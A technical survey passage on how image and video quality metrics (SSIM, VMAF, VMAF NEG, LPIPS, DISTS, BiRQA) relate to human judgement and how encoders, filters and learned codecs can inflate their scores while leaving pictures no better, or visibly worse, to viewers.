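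Blau and Michaeli also compared 16 algorithms that enlarge photographs fourfold in each direction. They plotted each algorithm's NIQE score, a stand-in for perceptual quality, against six full-reference measures, including SSIM, MS-SSIM and VIF. In every plot, no algorithm did well on both measures, and among those that came closest, lower distortion went with worse NIQE scores. The comparison covers only 16 algorithms and NIQE can itself be wrong, so the evidence for a real limit comes from the theorem.

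The tradeoff differs from gaming. Even if a metric perfectly predicted how people rate an image shown beside its original, a network trained on it could still produce images that people would recognise as restored without seeing the original. That wouldn't be gaming, because the metric would still accurately measure the quality it is meant to measure. It would become gaming if someone presented the score as evidence of realism, which a comparison with a reference doesn't measure.

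### Is realism a property of one image?

A restorer that always outputs a black pixel illustrates the main objection to Blau and Michaeli's definition. Each black pixel looks normal, and only someone who saw many outputs would notice that white never appears. Hamdi, Wagner and Gündüz (2025) argue in *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism* that such definitions match human vision poorly. People quickly spot flaws in a single image, but they couldn't tell the full range of natural images from a random selection out of a very large fixed set.

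Theis (2024) points out in *What makes an image realistic?* that the best test for telling two distributions apart depends on both of them, but someone judging realism may have only one image or a few. *A Synonymous Variational Perspective on the Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* (2026) notes that researchers adopt divergences as a modelling assumption rather than deriving them from first principles.

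The objection is much weaker for blur than for the missing white pixels. A grey pixel is wrong on its own if every original is black or white, and viewers can see that a lawn has no texture without comparing it with other lawns.

The conflict also holds under a different definition, at least in theory. Hamdi and colleagues replaced the divergence with critics, functions that score how untypical a single output is, and required the average score to stay bounded for every critic that a computer could run. For long sequences of independent symbols, this gave the same limit on compression as the distributional definition. However, the encoder and decoder no longer had to share a large supply of random numbers, as the older theory required, unless a critic scored impractically large batches of outputs at once. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph aren't independent, so the result supports the tradeoff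 for real images but doesn't prove it.

How much realism raises the error depends heavily on how realism is defined. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (Chen and Khisti, 2026) gives formulas for compressed data. For a Gaussian source with a variance of 1 and half a bit per symbol, they give a lowest possible MSE of 0.50 with no realism requirement. The minimum rises to 0.59 if each symbol must have the right distribution on its own. It is 1.00, twice the minimum without realism, if the whole sequence must have the right distribution and the encoder and decoder share no random numbers.

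Chen and Khisti also note that an encoder that minimises MSE alone allocates no bits to signal components whose variance falls below a threshold, while one that must also meet a realism constraint allocates some to every component. The low-variance components often carry fine detail.

Partial realism is much cheaper than perfect realism. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) uses a formula that Freirich and colleagues derived in 2021 for MSE and the Wasserstein-2 distance, a divergence based on how far one would have to move one distribution to turn it into the other:

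D(P) = D* + (max{P* − P, 0})²

D* is the lowest possible MSE, and P* is the distance between natural images and the outputs that achieve it. The extra MSE grows with the square of the distance closed, so closing half of it adds only a quarter of the extra MSE that perfect realism would need. Since perfect realism at most doubles the MSE, closing half the distance raises it by at most 25 per cent, or about 1 decibel. *Flow Map Denoisers* and *Stage-wise Distortion-Perception Traversal in Zero-shot Inverse Problems with Diffusion Models* (2026) both present restorers that let a user choose a balance between MSE and realism along this curve.

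*Characterization of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Finite Channels with Arbitrary Metrics* (2024) proves that, for signals with a finite set of values, such as the black and white pixel, the curve consists of straight segments whatever the distortion measure. In the pixel example, each increase of 10 percentage points in the share of white outputs, up to the correct 30 per cent, adds 4 percentage points to the error rate.

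### Systems trained and reported on SSIM

Research on 3D Gaussian splatting both trains on SSIM and reports it. The method represents a scene as millions of soft, coloured blobs and adjusts them until rendered views match a set of photographs. It can then render the scene from new viewpoints in real time. *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering* (2023) introduced the method with a loss that weights mean absolute error at 0.8 and SSIM at 0.2. *SprintGS* (November 2026) speeds up the calculation but keeps the same loss, weights and 11 by 11 SSIM window.

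*Duplex-GS* (2025) reports that this loss often produces unsatisfying images that lack fine detail, particularly at high resolution. Özyılkan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this complaint in *Drop-In Perceptual Optimization for 3D Gaussian Splatting*, using 39,320 comparisons by 428 people. They trained splats on Wasserstein distortion, which compares the average and spread of neural network features in each small area. A texture with the right statistics scores well even if its individual spots are in the wrong places. Their best version, WD-R, adds a smaller amount of the original loss.

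Viewers saw two renderings beside the real photograph and chose the one that looked closer to it. They chose WD-R 2.3 times as often as the original loss, and 1.5 times as often as Perceptual-GS, a competing method that also trains on SSIM. The SSIM scores put WD-R last of the three on every group of scenes:

| Scenes | Original loss | Perceptual-GS | WD-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blending | 0.903 | 0.905 | 0.839 |
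| Mip-NeRF 360, indoor | 0.922 | 0.929 | 0.881 |
| Mip-NeRF 360, outdoor | 0.708 | 0.726 | 0.677 |
| Tanks & Temples | 0.846 | 0.856 | 0.791 |
| BungeeNeRF | 0.914 | 0.918 | 0.881 |

SSIM correctly ranked the two methods that train on it. Perceptual-GS scored higher than the original loss everywhere, and viewers also rated it higher. The SSIM ranking was wrong when one of the methods was trained mainly for a different goal. SSIM scores can therefore track progress among similar systems and still rank a better system of a different kind below them.

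Özyılkan and colleagues suggest that WD-R scores lower because the other methods train on SSIM. That is probably part of the reason, although WD-R's loss also includes some SSIM. The blur calculation provides another reason. Wasserstein distortion accepts a plausible texture with its spots in new places, and SSIM scores such a texture below a smooth patch, even if no competitor has trained on SSIM.

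The viewers were judging closeness to an original they could see, so they didn't simply prefer an attractive image to a faithful one. But the study can't show how much of the blur comes from SSIM, because mean absolute error has four times SSIM's weight in the original loss and also favours smooth guesses.

WD-R also won on LPIPS and DISTS, but this is weaker evidence than the ratings. Both metrics use features from VGG, as does Wasserstein distortion, so they aren't fully independent of it. WD-R scored slightly worse than the original loss on the indoor Mip-NeRF 360 scenes under CMMD, a set-level metric based on a different network.

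When Özyılkan and colleagues trained on Wasserstein distortion alone with a limited number of splats, the optimiser sometimes stretched a few of them into long, thin strands. The strands roughly matched the local statistics of a texture but looked like cobwebs. Adding the original loss suppressed them, because misplaced strands increase the pixel error.

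## Video encoders tuned to SSIM and VMAF

Engineers tuned video encoders to quality metrics years before anyone trained a neural network on SSIM. An encoder compresses a video into a limited number of bits, and a decoder in the viewer's device rebuilds the pictures. Together they are called a codec. Since the bit limit rules out a perfect copy, the metric used for tuning affects which errors remain.

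### How an encoder spends its bits

An encoder splits each frame into blocks and can code each block in many ways, some cheap and rough, others expensive and accurate. It picks the option with the lowest cost:

J = D + λ·R

D is the error, R is the number of bits, and λ sets how much extra error is allowed for each bit saved. Suppose the encoder can store a block in 40 bits with a squared error of 900, or in 100 bits with a squared error of 500. If λ is 5, D + λR is 1,100 for the first version and 1,000 for the second, so the encoder picks the second, more accurate version.

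A metric setting changes how the encoder measures D. An encoder tuned to SSIM, for example, gives less weight to errors in a textured block. If it halves the error term in this block, the costs become 650 and 750. The encoder now chooses the rough version and can use the 60 bits it saves on a smoother part of the picture.

The effect on a whole frame can be large. Take a frame that is half smooth, with a variance of 25, and half textured, with a variance of 2,500. As a rule of thumb, each extra bit per pixel cuts the squared error to a quarter. With an average of 2.82 bits per pixel, the best divisions for the two metrics are:

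| Tuned to | Bits per pixel, smooth / textured | MSE, smooth / textured | PSNR (dB) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 1.16 / 4.48 | 5 / 5 | 41.1 | 0.98 |
| SSIM | 2.55 / 3.10 | 0.7 / 34 | 35.7 | 0.99 |

Streaming video uses far fewer bits than this, but the bits move in the same direction. Each setting scores best on its own metric. Viewers may well prefer the SSIM version because texture hides some error, but the table alone isn't enough to tell.

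### x264's metric settings

x264, a free encoder for the H.264 video standard, has one setting for PSNR and another for SSIM. In May 2010 one of its developers, Jason Garrett-Glaser, replied on the project's mailing list to someone who had compared x264 with VP8, a rival codec, on both metrics. Garrett-Glaser (2010), in *VP8 versus x264*, advised turning off the psychovisual options in both encoders and using the setting that matched the metric. These options favour detail that looks right over detail that matches the original pixel by pixel, and both PSNR and SSIM penalise that.

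The other person then asked for an example of a video that looks better with a lower PSNR. Garrett-Glaser answered that any video would do, because encoding it without the PSNR setting makes it look much better and gives it a much lower PSNR. This is a developer's opinion rather than a viewing test, but it comes from someone who maintained the setting and didn't recommend it for watching video.

The advice was still sensible for a comparison on PSNR. VP8 was tuned for PSNR by default, so testing both encoders at their default settings would have penalised x264 for features meant to improve its pictures. Tuning both for PSNR makes the comparison fair, but the result then describes videos that ordinary x264 users don't normally see.

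Newer encoders have similar settings. *Add a VQ mode*, a proposed change to the SVT-AV1 encoder, adds a visual-quality mode alongside the regular PSNR mode. In noisy video, the new mode smooths less between frames and switches off a clean-up filter to keep the picture sharp.

### Why contrast raises VMAF

Netflix developed VMAF, to predict viewers' ratings more accurately than PSNR or SSIM. In the experiment by Kuznetsov and colleagues, it gave a badly damaged image a higher score than a perfect copy. *VMAF v1* (Bampis, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls it a de facto standard for the video industry. The original version calculates VIF at four resolutions, a detail loss metric (DLM) and the amount of motion between frames. A regression model fitted to human ratings combines these into a score, which the software normally limits to between 0 and 100.

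Li (2020), in *On VMAF’s property in the presence of image enhancement operations*, explains why this score can rise when someone adds contrast. VIF treats each small area of the test image as the original multiplied by a gain g, plus noise. For one area in which the original has variance σ², the added noise has variance σv² and the eye's own noise has variance σn²:

VIF = log₂(1 + g²·σ² / (σv² + σn²)) / log₂(1 + σ² / σn²)

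Compression usually weakens detail, so g is below 1. Multiplying the contrast by 1.5 raises g to 1.5 and adds no noise. If σ² is 400 and σn² is 2, VIF rises to 1.15, which is higher than the score of 1 for a perfect copy.

DLM splits the test image's detail into a part that matches the original and a part that compression or some other process has added. The matching part normally can't be stronger than the original. But if the balance of horizontal and vertical detail has hardly changed, DLM classifies the stronger detail as contrast enhancement and counts all of it. DLM's value can then also exceed 1.

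Li demonstrated this on one frame of a standard test clip, with the upper limit of 100 switched off:

| Version of the frame | VIF at full resolution | DLM | VMAF | VMAF NEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 1.00 | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| Sharpened | 0.76 | 1.07 | 112.0 | 85.3 |
| Contrast spread by histogram equalisation | 1.05 | 1.17 | 144.0 | 78.7 |

The last column gives scores from a version of VMAF that Netflix designed to resist score gains from enhancement. Sharpening lowered VIF at all four resolutions, so all of the increase in VMAF came from DLM. Li accepts that moderate enhancement can please viewers, but writes that VMAF tends to overestimate quality even when the enhancement is excessive.

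SSIM can't go above 1, but it penalises contrast changes only lightly. When Li multiplied the contrast of a frame from the same clip, its PSNR fell to 24.4 decibels, but its SSIM was still 0.987 and its VMAF reached the limit of 100.

### Processing the video before compressing it

The simplest way to exploit this is to sharpen the video or raise its contrast before encoding, and score the result against the untouched original. Researchers at Moscow State University, which runs an annual comparison of video codecs, wanted to know whether competitors could cheat this way. In *Hacking VMAF with Video Color and Contrast Distortion*, Zvezdakova, Zvezdakov and colleagues (2019) processed four videos with a sharpening filter or histogram equalisation, using a search program to choose the filter settings for each video, and compressed them with x264 at 3 megabits per second.

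On a time-lapse of a bay, histogram equalisation raised VMAF from 68 to 74, while SSIM fell only from 0.88 to 0.86. Sharpening raised VMAF considerably on two of the other videos, but not on a video of a running crowd. The researchers thought the processed frames they printed looked almost the same as the originals, but they ran no viewing test.

Siniukov, Antsiferova and colleagues repeated the experiment with more filters and 618 videos in *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG* (2021). The most effective filter was a form of histogram equalisation that works on small areas separately and limits the added contrast. It raised VMAF by a median of 50.2 per cent and by as much as 218.8 per cent. The unprocessed videos already scored around 100, so gains this large are possible only without VMAF's usual upper limit. With the limit, a filter can at most recover the points lost to compression.

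The researchers then showed versions of six videos to 114 people, who picked the one with better visual quality from each pair. Viewers chose the original in 58.3 per cent of its comparisons with processed versions, even though processing had raised VMAF by 46 per cent on average. Siniukov's team concludes that the versions were mostly indistinguishable. Viewers may instead have disagreed about which was better, but in either case they didn't show the clear preference for processed video that the scores predicted.

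A tone-mapping method, which redistributes brightness across the picture, and a combination of brightness adjustment and sharpening each raised VMAF by roughly 35 per cent on average. But viewers ranked the tone-mapped videos highest, above the originals, and those with adjusted brightness and sharpening lowest. A rise in VMAF therefore doesn't show whether a filter has improved or damaged the picture.

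Some encoders now include such filters. The AV1 encoder libaom has a VMAF setting that, according to the source code published by AOMedia, the industry group behind AV1, sharpens the picture in steps and recalculates VMAF until the score stops rising. In the libaom developers' results, quoted by Siniukov and colleagues, most of the apparent saving came from changing the picture before compression. This preprocessing reduced the bitrate needed for a given VMAF by 37.91 per cent, while better allocation of bits reduced it by only 4.69 per cent.

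An encoder can be tuned to VMAF without calculating it. *Add and optimize TUNE-VMAF mode*, by Khalilkhemakhem and PDX-Runner, proposes a sharpening filter for SVT-AV1 that adjusts its strength to texture, noise and the level of compression. The filter also limits changes at strong edges to avoid losing too much PSNR. This limit may protect the picture, but it also makes PSNR less useful for detecting the sharpening.

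### The same trick with other metrics

Preprocessing can also game metrics that lack VMAF's particular features. Siniukov, Kulikov and Vatolin (2022), in *Applicability limitations of differentiable full-reference image-quality metrics*, trained neural networks to alter photographs before JPEG compression, one for each of four metrics: VIF; HaarPSI, which compares local patterns of detail; and the network-based metrics LPIPS and DISTS. Each network had 32,707 weights, so it was small enough to build into an encoder.

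The researchers trained on 11,000 images, using an imitation of JPEG that let them calculate gradients, and tested on 1,500 others. At very strong compression, the altered images scored better in 83 per cent of cases for HaarPSI, 93.6 per cent for DISTS, 97.8 per cent for LPIPS and 100 per cent for VIF. The gains were smaller with ordinary JPEG software, averaging about 20 per cent for VIF and 2 per cent for HaarPSI.

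In a viewing test, 531 people compared pairs of compressed images, one of which a network had altered beforehand:

| Target metric | Altered image scored better | People preferred the altered image |
|---|---|---|
| DISTS | 73.8% | 22.4% |
| LPIPS | 90.0% | 32.2% |
| HaarPSI | 57.5% | 17.9% |
| VIF | 76.3% | 1.3% |

This is stronger evidence of gaming than the video study, because people clearly preferred the unaltered images. The VIF result also matters for VMAF, which takes four of its inputs from VIF. But the test used only a few image pairs, so the exact percentages could change with other pictures.

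PSNR and SSIM exposed the altered images best, because their scores generally fell when the target metric's score rose. DISTS failed to detect images altered to suit LPIPS, which the researchers suggest may be because the two metrics are built alike. A check with PSNR or SSIM works only if the optimisation excludes those metrics. The researchers propose, as future work, a network that raises every metric at once.

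### How VMAF NEG limits the gain

Netflix responded to these problems in 2020 with VMAF NEG ("no enhancement gain"). It keeps the same features but caps VIF's gain g at 1 and the strength of detail in DLM at its level in the original. In Li's example, the sharpened and equalised frames score well below the original under VMAF NEG, instead of above it.

NEG also reversed the ranking of two libaom encodes of the same frame at the same quality setting. VMAF scored the encode tuned for VMAF at 104.8 and the ordinary one at 95.1, while NEG scored them at 87.7 and 93.4. On two collections of compressed videos, Li found that switching from VMAF to NEG preserved the correlation with human ratings and typically lowered scores by 1 to 3 points.

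But the limit applies only to detail stronger than the original's. Suppose compression weakens the detail in an area to 80 per cent of its original strength. If the encoder first sharpens the area by 25 per cent, the two changes cancel out, g rises from 0.8 to 1, and NEG counts the whole increase. NEG therefore can't distinguish an encoder that preserved the detail from one that sharpened it before compression.

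This probably explains why Siniukov and colleagues could still raise NEG on compressed video. Adjusting brightness and sharpening increased the score by 5.93 per cent on average and by up to 23.6 per cent, with gains above 5 per cent on 15 of 22 videos. In a revised version of *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG*, they add that videos tuned for NEG look better than those tuned for VMAF. They didn't report a separate viewing test of the NEG versions, so it isn't clear how much of the gain is gaming and how much is recovered detail.

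Encoder developers also began to tune for NEG, the new version of VMAF. AOMedia's *Add tune=vmaf_neg mode* introduces a libaom setting that searches for the sharpening that scores best on NEG. Developers had seen from the original VMAF setting how much they could gain by optimising for a popular metric, and NEG is popular for comparing codecs.

### Training codecs on VMAF NEG

A learned codec, whose encoder and decoder are neural networks, has millions of weights, so it can exploit a metric in many more ways than a sharpening filter with a few adjustable settings. In *On Optimizing Image Codecs for VMAF NEG*, Fingscheidt, Karabutov and colleagues (2026) further trained either the encoder or the decoder of three learned image codecs on NEG, leaving the other half unchanged. They kept the average bitrates within 1 per cent of each other and tested on the Kodak photographs.

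| Codec | Version | PSNR (dB) | VMAF NEG, brightness channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng2020 | Before training on NEG | 31.55 | 79.78 |
| | Encoder trained on NEG | 29.22 | 82.83 |
| | Decoder trained on NEG | 13.86 | 85.10 |
| Mbt2018 | Before training on NEG | 31.68 | 78.75 |
| | Encoder trained on NEG | 29.94 | 82.48 |
| | Decoder trained on NEG | 20.91 | 82.03 |
| TCM | Before training on NEG | 35.20 | 87.23 |
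| | Encoder trained on NEG | 31.91 | 89.37 |
| | Decoder trained on NEG | 13.61 | 89.88 |

NEG rose in every case, but training the decoder greatly lowered PSNR. For Cheng2020, the squared error grew about 59-fold. The Cheng2020 decoder produced horizontal lines across the picture and ringing around edges, while the other two decoders added fine checkerboard patterns. Training the encoder does less damage because the pictures still have to pass through a decoder that learned to produce ordinary images, a restriction that is lost when the decoder itself is trained on NEG.

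NEG's design suggests a further cause. Neither VIF nor DLM measures an area's average brightness, since VIF uses only variances and covariances, and DLM uses only detail. Training a decoder on NEG alone therefore doesn't prevent brightness and colour from drifting. TCM's results fit this explanation, since its PSNR fell to 13.61 decibels while its MS-SSIM, which penalises brightness errors only weakly, was still 0.931. But Fingscheidt's team doesn't report such a drift, and Cheng2020's MS-SSIM of 0.538 indicates serious damage to the pattern as well.

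Training one part of a decoder at a time showed that most of the damage came from the last few layers. Cheng2020's final block has about 10,000 weights, yet training it alone for one pass through the data cut PSNR by 8 decibels.

The researchers' remedy is a loss that mixes three metrics:

loss = R + λ·[α·MSE + β·β′·(1 − MS-SSIM) + γ·γ′·(100 − VMAF NEG)]

R is the bitrate, β′ and γ′ put the three metrics on a similar scale, and α, β and γ are shares that add up to 1. Even small shares of the other metrics prevented the collapse. With 80 per cent NEG and 10 per cent each of MSE and MS-SSIM, Cheng2020's decoder had a PSNR of 31.09 decibels instead of 13.86, and its NEG score was still 2 points above the starting value.

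Fingscheidt and colleagues chose the best mix by ranking each version on all three metrics for all three codecs and adding up the ranks. The best encoder mix was 20 per cent MSE, 40 per cent MS-SSIM and 40 per cent NEG. Compared with training on MSE alone, it raised Cheng2020's NEG score from 79.70 to 81.65 but lowered its PSNR by half a decibel.

For decoders, the best mix was 80 per cent MSE and 10 per cent of each of the others, but this result is less certain. The mix's NEG score for Cheng2020 is 82.22, which is higher than the scores for mixes with two to eight times as much NEG. In the other codecs, the score rises steadily with NEG's share. If 82.22 is a misprint for 80.22, three decoder mixes tie for first place.

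The ranking also uses only metrics that appear in the loss, so it shows that the mix balances those metrics, but not whether the pictures improved. The researchers inspected sample images themselves and preferred the winning encoder mix. Among the decoders, only the one trained purely on NEG looked clearly worse to them. Viewers haven't rated either result, so the evidence that the mix prevents severe damage is much stronger than the evidence that it improves quality.

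NEG still has a good record as a measurement. Streaming Learning Center's *When Metrics Don't Mislead* describes a study in which VMAF and NEG both correlated at around 0.9 with human ratings, with no measurable drop in accuracy for neural codecs. But that figure doesn't cover codecs later trained on NEG.

### Is enhancement part of an encoder's job?

One side in this dispute argues that if viewers prefer the sharpened video, its quality is higher and the score should rise. A streaming service cares about the picture its customers see, whichever part of the software improved it. The tone-mapped videos support this view, since people preferred them to the originals and a metric that always penalised enhancement would have scored them too low.

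The other side holds that an encoder should reproduce the video it receives. A director may have chosen soft contrast deliberately, and thenote.app's *VMAF v1*, a summary of Netflix's 2026 announcement, gives preserving creative intent as the reason the new version turns the NEG limit on by default. Enhancement also accumulates across encodes, so if each one raises contrast by 10 per cent, a clip encoded by five services in turn ends up with 61 per cent more contrast than its maker intended.

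Enhancement also makes encoders hard to compare. Anyone can put the same sharpening filter in front of a rival encoder, so the gain in score doesn't show which one compresses better. Li notes that the filter is difficult to separate from the encoder, especially in commercial products whose code is secret.

Much of the disagreement comes from using the scores for different purposes. Fora Soft's *VMAF-NEG* recommends ordinary VMAF for predicting the quality that viewers receive and NEG for comparing encoders. This division is reasonable, but ordinary VMAF still overrates excessive sharpening, and NEG still counts some sharpening as better compression. According to Fora Soft's *Our benchmark methodology*, the test rules for AV2, AV1's successor, require both metrics along with PSNR, SSIM, MS-SSIM, a colour metric and a banding metric, which reduces the reliance on either one.

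A viewing test can show whether a particular encoder's gain is real. The VMAF results for libaom imply that sharpening saves 37.91 per cent of the bitrate. If that is right, viewers should find the sharpened video as good as an unsharpened one with about 1.6 times the bitrate. If they prefer the unsharpened one, at least part of the saving comes from gaming VMAF. Repeating the test at several sharpening strengths would also show where viewers stop liking the extra sharpness while VMAF continues to rise.

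A claim about better compression needs a different test, in which both encoders use the same filter and bitrate. If the advantage disappears, it came from the filter. The question viewers are asked also has to match the claim. Siniukov's participants chose the video with the best visual quality, which suits a claim about enhancement. To test a claim about fidelity, viewers need to see the original and say which version is closer to it.

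## Learned full-reference metrics: LPIPS, DISTS and their successors

VMAF fits a small model to a few hand-designed measures. LPIPS and DISTS instead compare images using the internal features of a neural network trained to recognise objects in photographs. These features help with two of SSIM's known weaknesses, blur and unmatched texture. But a network is much more complicated than SSIM's formula, so it is harder to predict which damaged images will score well.

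### How LPIPS compares two images

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). An image-recognition network processes a picture in layers, each of which produces a stack of feature maps, or channels. Each map records how strongly one kind of pattern appears at each position. Early layers mostly respond to edges and colours, and later ones to larger shapes.

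LPIPS works as follows:

1. Run the reference x and the test image y through the same network, and keep the feature maps from several layers.
2. At each position in a layer, treat the channel values as a vector and scale it to length 1.
3. Subtract one image's vector from the other's, multiply each channel by a fitted weight, and add up the squares.
4. Average over all positions in the layer, then add up the layers.

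d(x, y) = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) · Σₚ ‖wₗ ⊙ (x̂ₗₚ − ŷₗₚ)‖²

Here l is the layer, p is the position, Hₗ and Wₗ are the layer's height and width, x̂ and ŷ are the scaled vectors, and wₗ holds the channel weights. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying channel by channel. A distance of 0 is best.

LPIPS scales each vector to unit length, so it compares the mix of patterns at each position but not their overall strength. Suppose a layer has two channels, with values of 3 and 4 in the reference. If the test image has 6 and 8 at the same position, both vectors scale to (0.6, 0.8) and the distance is 0, even though both responses have doubled. If the test image has 4 and 3 instead, the distance is 0.08 with weights of 1.

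To fit the weights, Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 human choices. For each choice, a person saw a patch of 64 by 64 pixels with two damaged versions and picked the version closer to the original. The standard form of LPIPS fits only the channel weights (1,472 in the VGG version) and leaves the network unchanged. Retraining the whole network on the choices improved its predictions for the artificial damage it had trained on, but made them worse for the output of real image-processing software.

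They measured agreement as the share of individual human choices that a metric matches. SSIM matched 63.1 per cent, and the three networks matched 67.0 to 68.9 per cent without fitted weights. People matched each other 73.9 per cent of the time. *E-LPIPS* (Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen, 2019) reports that with fitted weights the VGG version reaches 68.7 per cent and the SqueezeNet version 70.1 per cent. LPIPS therefore closes roughly half to two-thirds of the gap between SSIM's agreement with people and people's agreement with each other.

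A metric can score higher than the human figure. If 80 per cent of people prefer one image, two people chosen at random agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68 per cent, while a metric that picks the popular image matches 80 per cent of people's choices.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at image pairs for which SSIM and another network's features gave conflicting results. When the network's distance was large but the SSIM score was high, the damage usually included blur. SSIM gives a smooth patch a higher score than a plausible texture that doesn't match the reference, so a metric that penalises blur more should correct this known error.

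### How DISTS tolerates new texture

LPIPS still compares features position by position, so it penalises a texture whose details have moved. *Image Quality Assessment: Unifying Structure and Texture Similarity* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a photograph of grass, a JPEG-damaged copy and a fresh crop of the same grass. People rated the fresh crop as the better match to the photograph, but SSIM, LPIPS and six other metrics all scored the JPEG copy higher.

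The same researchers designed DISTS, or Deep Image Structure and Texture Similarity, to get such cases right. It applies two terms modelled on SSIM to each feature map of a modified VGG network:

l = (2·μx·μy + c₁) / (μx² + μy² + c₁)

s = (2·σxy + c₂) / (σx² + σy² + c₂)

DISTS = 1 − Σ (α·l + β·s)

The means, variances and covariance cover a whole feature map instead of a small window. The sum runs over 1,475 maps, and the positive weights α and β add up to 1 across all of them. Lower scores are better.

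The term l compares texture. A map that responds to fine blades of grass has about the same average for any crop of the same lawn, wherever the individual blades are. To test how much these averages capture, Ding and colleagues adjusted random images until all 1,475 averages matched those of a texture photograph. The results looked similar to the original texture.

Suppose a feature map that responds to grass averages 4 in the reference. It also averages 4 on invented grass, so l is 1. On a smooth patch it averages 1, so l is 8/17, or 0.47. The covariance is about zero in both cases, so s contributes almost nothing. The invented grass therefore scores higher than the smooth patch, whereas on SSIM it scored 0.54 and the patch scored 0.70.

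Ding and colleagues fitted DISTS's weights both to match human ratings of 10,125 damaged photographs and to give a small distance between patches cut from the same texture. They then tested it on ten textures, each with 15 altered or newly synthesised versions, which ten people ranked by similarity to the original. DISTS reached a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.39 for LPIPS and 0.31 for SSIM. The researchers built this collection to test the property they had designed for, so the result shows that the design works but is weaker evidence of how well DISTS handles other kinds of damage.

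DISTS also includes the original pixels as a "zeroth" layer, with weights that can't fall below 0.02. This makes the comparison injective, so only the reference can get a perfect score. But in the DISTS paper, images are shrunk to 256 pixels on the shorter side before scoring, which removes the guarantee for larger images.

Because the texture term uses whole-image averages, it also can't penalise the right amount of texture in the wrong place, so only the structure term can do that. *Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (2021) presents A-DISTS, a successor to DISTS that varies the balance between the two terms across the image.

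### DreamSim and BiRQA

DreamSim, from 2023, is meant for broader judgements of similarity that also depend on what a picture shows. As Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, describe it, DreamSim joins the outputs of three large image networks (DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP) into one vector f(x) for the whole image. Its distance depends on the angle between the two vectors:

d(x, y) = 1 − cos(f(x), f(y))

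DreamSim is tuned on human choices about which of two variations looks more like a reference image. It represents each picture as one vector with far fewer numbers than the picture has pixels, so some different pictures must share a vector. It is useful for finding similar images but a poor choice for checking whether a codec has preserved fine detail.

*BiRQA* (Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2026) returns to the narrower task of rating image damage. Its network takes as input four maps that compare or describe the two images: local SSIM, local information content, colour difference and fine texture patterns. It combines these at four resolutions into one score. Adding the raw images as a further input made its predictions worse. BiRQA processes about 15 full-HD frames per second on a data-centre graphics card, roughly three times as many as TOPIQ, a strong metric from 2024.

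These are rank correlations with human ratings on three collections that none of the learned metrics had trained on:

| Metric | Year | LIVE | CSIQ | TID2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 2004 | 0.948 | 0.865 | 0.727 |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 2018 | 0.932 | 0.876 | 0.670 |
| DISTS | 2020 | 0.954 | 0.929 | 0.830 |
| BiRQA | 2026 | 0.977 | 0.967 | 0.921 |

LPIPS does worse than SSIM on two of the three collections, despite its clear lead on the patch comparisons it was built for. VSI, a hand-designed metric from 2014, reaches 0.897 on TID2013, so a metric can improve on SSIM without learning. The BiRQA figures come from its developers. BiRQA is slightly behind TOPIQ on CSIQ and leads it by less than 0.01 on the other collections.

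### Oversensitivity and blindness

Kettunen and colleagues say that a similarity metric should give a small distance when people find two images similar and a large distance when people find them very different. A metric that fails the first requirement is oversensitive, meaning that a barely visible change can move its score a lot. If it fails the second, it gives good scores to some images that people can see are badly damaged.

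Blindness to visible errors matters more for gaming than oversensitivity to faint changes, because an optimiser that must leave some visible error can choose one that barely worsens the score. Oversensitivity also matters when a faint change improves the score, but the picture still looks much the same.

Kettunen and colleagues tested LPIPS for both failures on 30 photographs. To test for blindness, they first added slight noise to a photograph and measured its LPIPS distance from the original. They then searched for an image as close as possible to a completely different photograph, while keeping its LPIPS distance from the original no greater than the noisy copy's. With the VGG version of LPIPS, the resulting images were on average 16 times as far from the original in pixel terms as the noisy copy, which corresponds to a PSNR about 24 decibels lower. They looked very different from the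 original, even though their LPIPS distance was no greater than that of slight noise.

To test for oversensitivity, the researchers searched for the largest LPIPS distance they could produce while keeping the pixel error as small as that of slight noise. With the VGG version, the distances averaged 3.1 times the typical distance between two unrelated photographs, but the altered images still looked very similar to their originals. The researchers made these visual judgements themselves, without a viewing test, but the effects are so large that a panel would be unlikely to overturn the judgements.

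One property of LPIPS helps to explain both results. For a small change v to an image x, the distance is approximately:

d(x, x + v) ≈ ½ · vᵀHv

The matrix H describes how steeply the distance rises for each pattern of pixel changes. On small images, the steepest pattern was on average about 112 million times as steep as the shallowest. Because the distance grows with the square of the change, a change in the shallowest pattern can be about 10,000 times as large as one in the steepest and have the same effect on the score. The approximation breaks down for large changes, but it shows that a metric can be extremely sensitive to some patterns and barely sensitive to others.

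### How often faint changes reverse a choice

In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) measured oversensitivity on a larger scale. They used 12,227 sets from the LPIPS data in which all five people picked the same version as closer to the original. They altered the version the metric scored as closer, changing no pixel value by more than about 4 levels out of 255, and counted how often the metric switched to the other version.

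| Metric | Correct before the change | Correct choices reversed | Correct before and after | Correct choices reversed by changing one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 80% | 24% | 61% | 43% |
| SSIM | 81% | 54% | 38% | 18% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92% | 78% | 20% | 82% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 90% | 88% | 11% | 66% |
| DISTS | 91% | 21% | 72% | 67% |

LPIPS is much more accurate than SSIM before an attack but much less accurate afterwards. DISTS stays ahead of SSIM when the attack spreads its changes across the image, but altering a single pixel is enough to reverse two-thirds of its correct choices. Using network features therefore doesn't by itself determine how stable a metric is.

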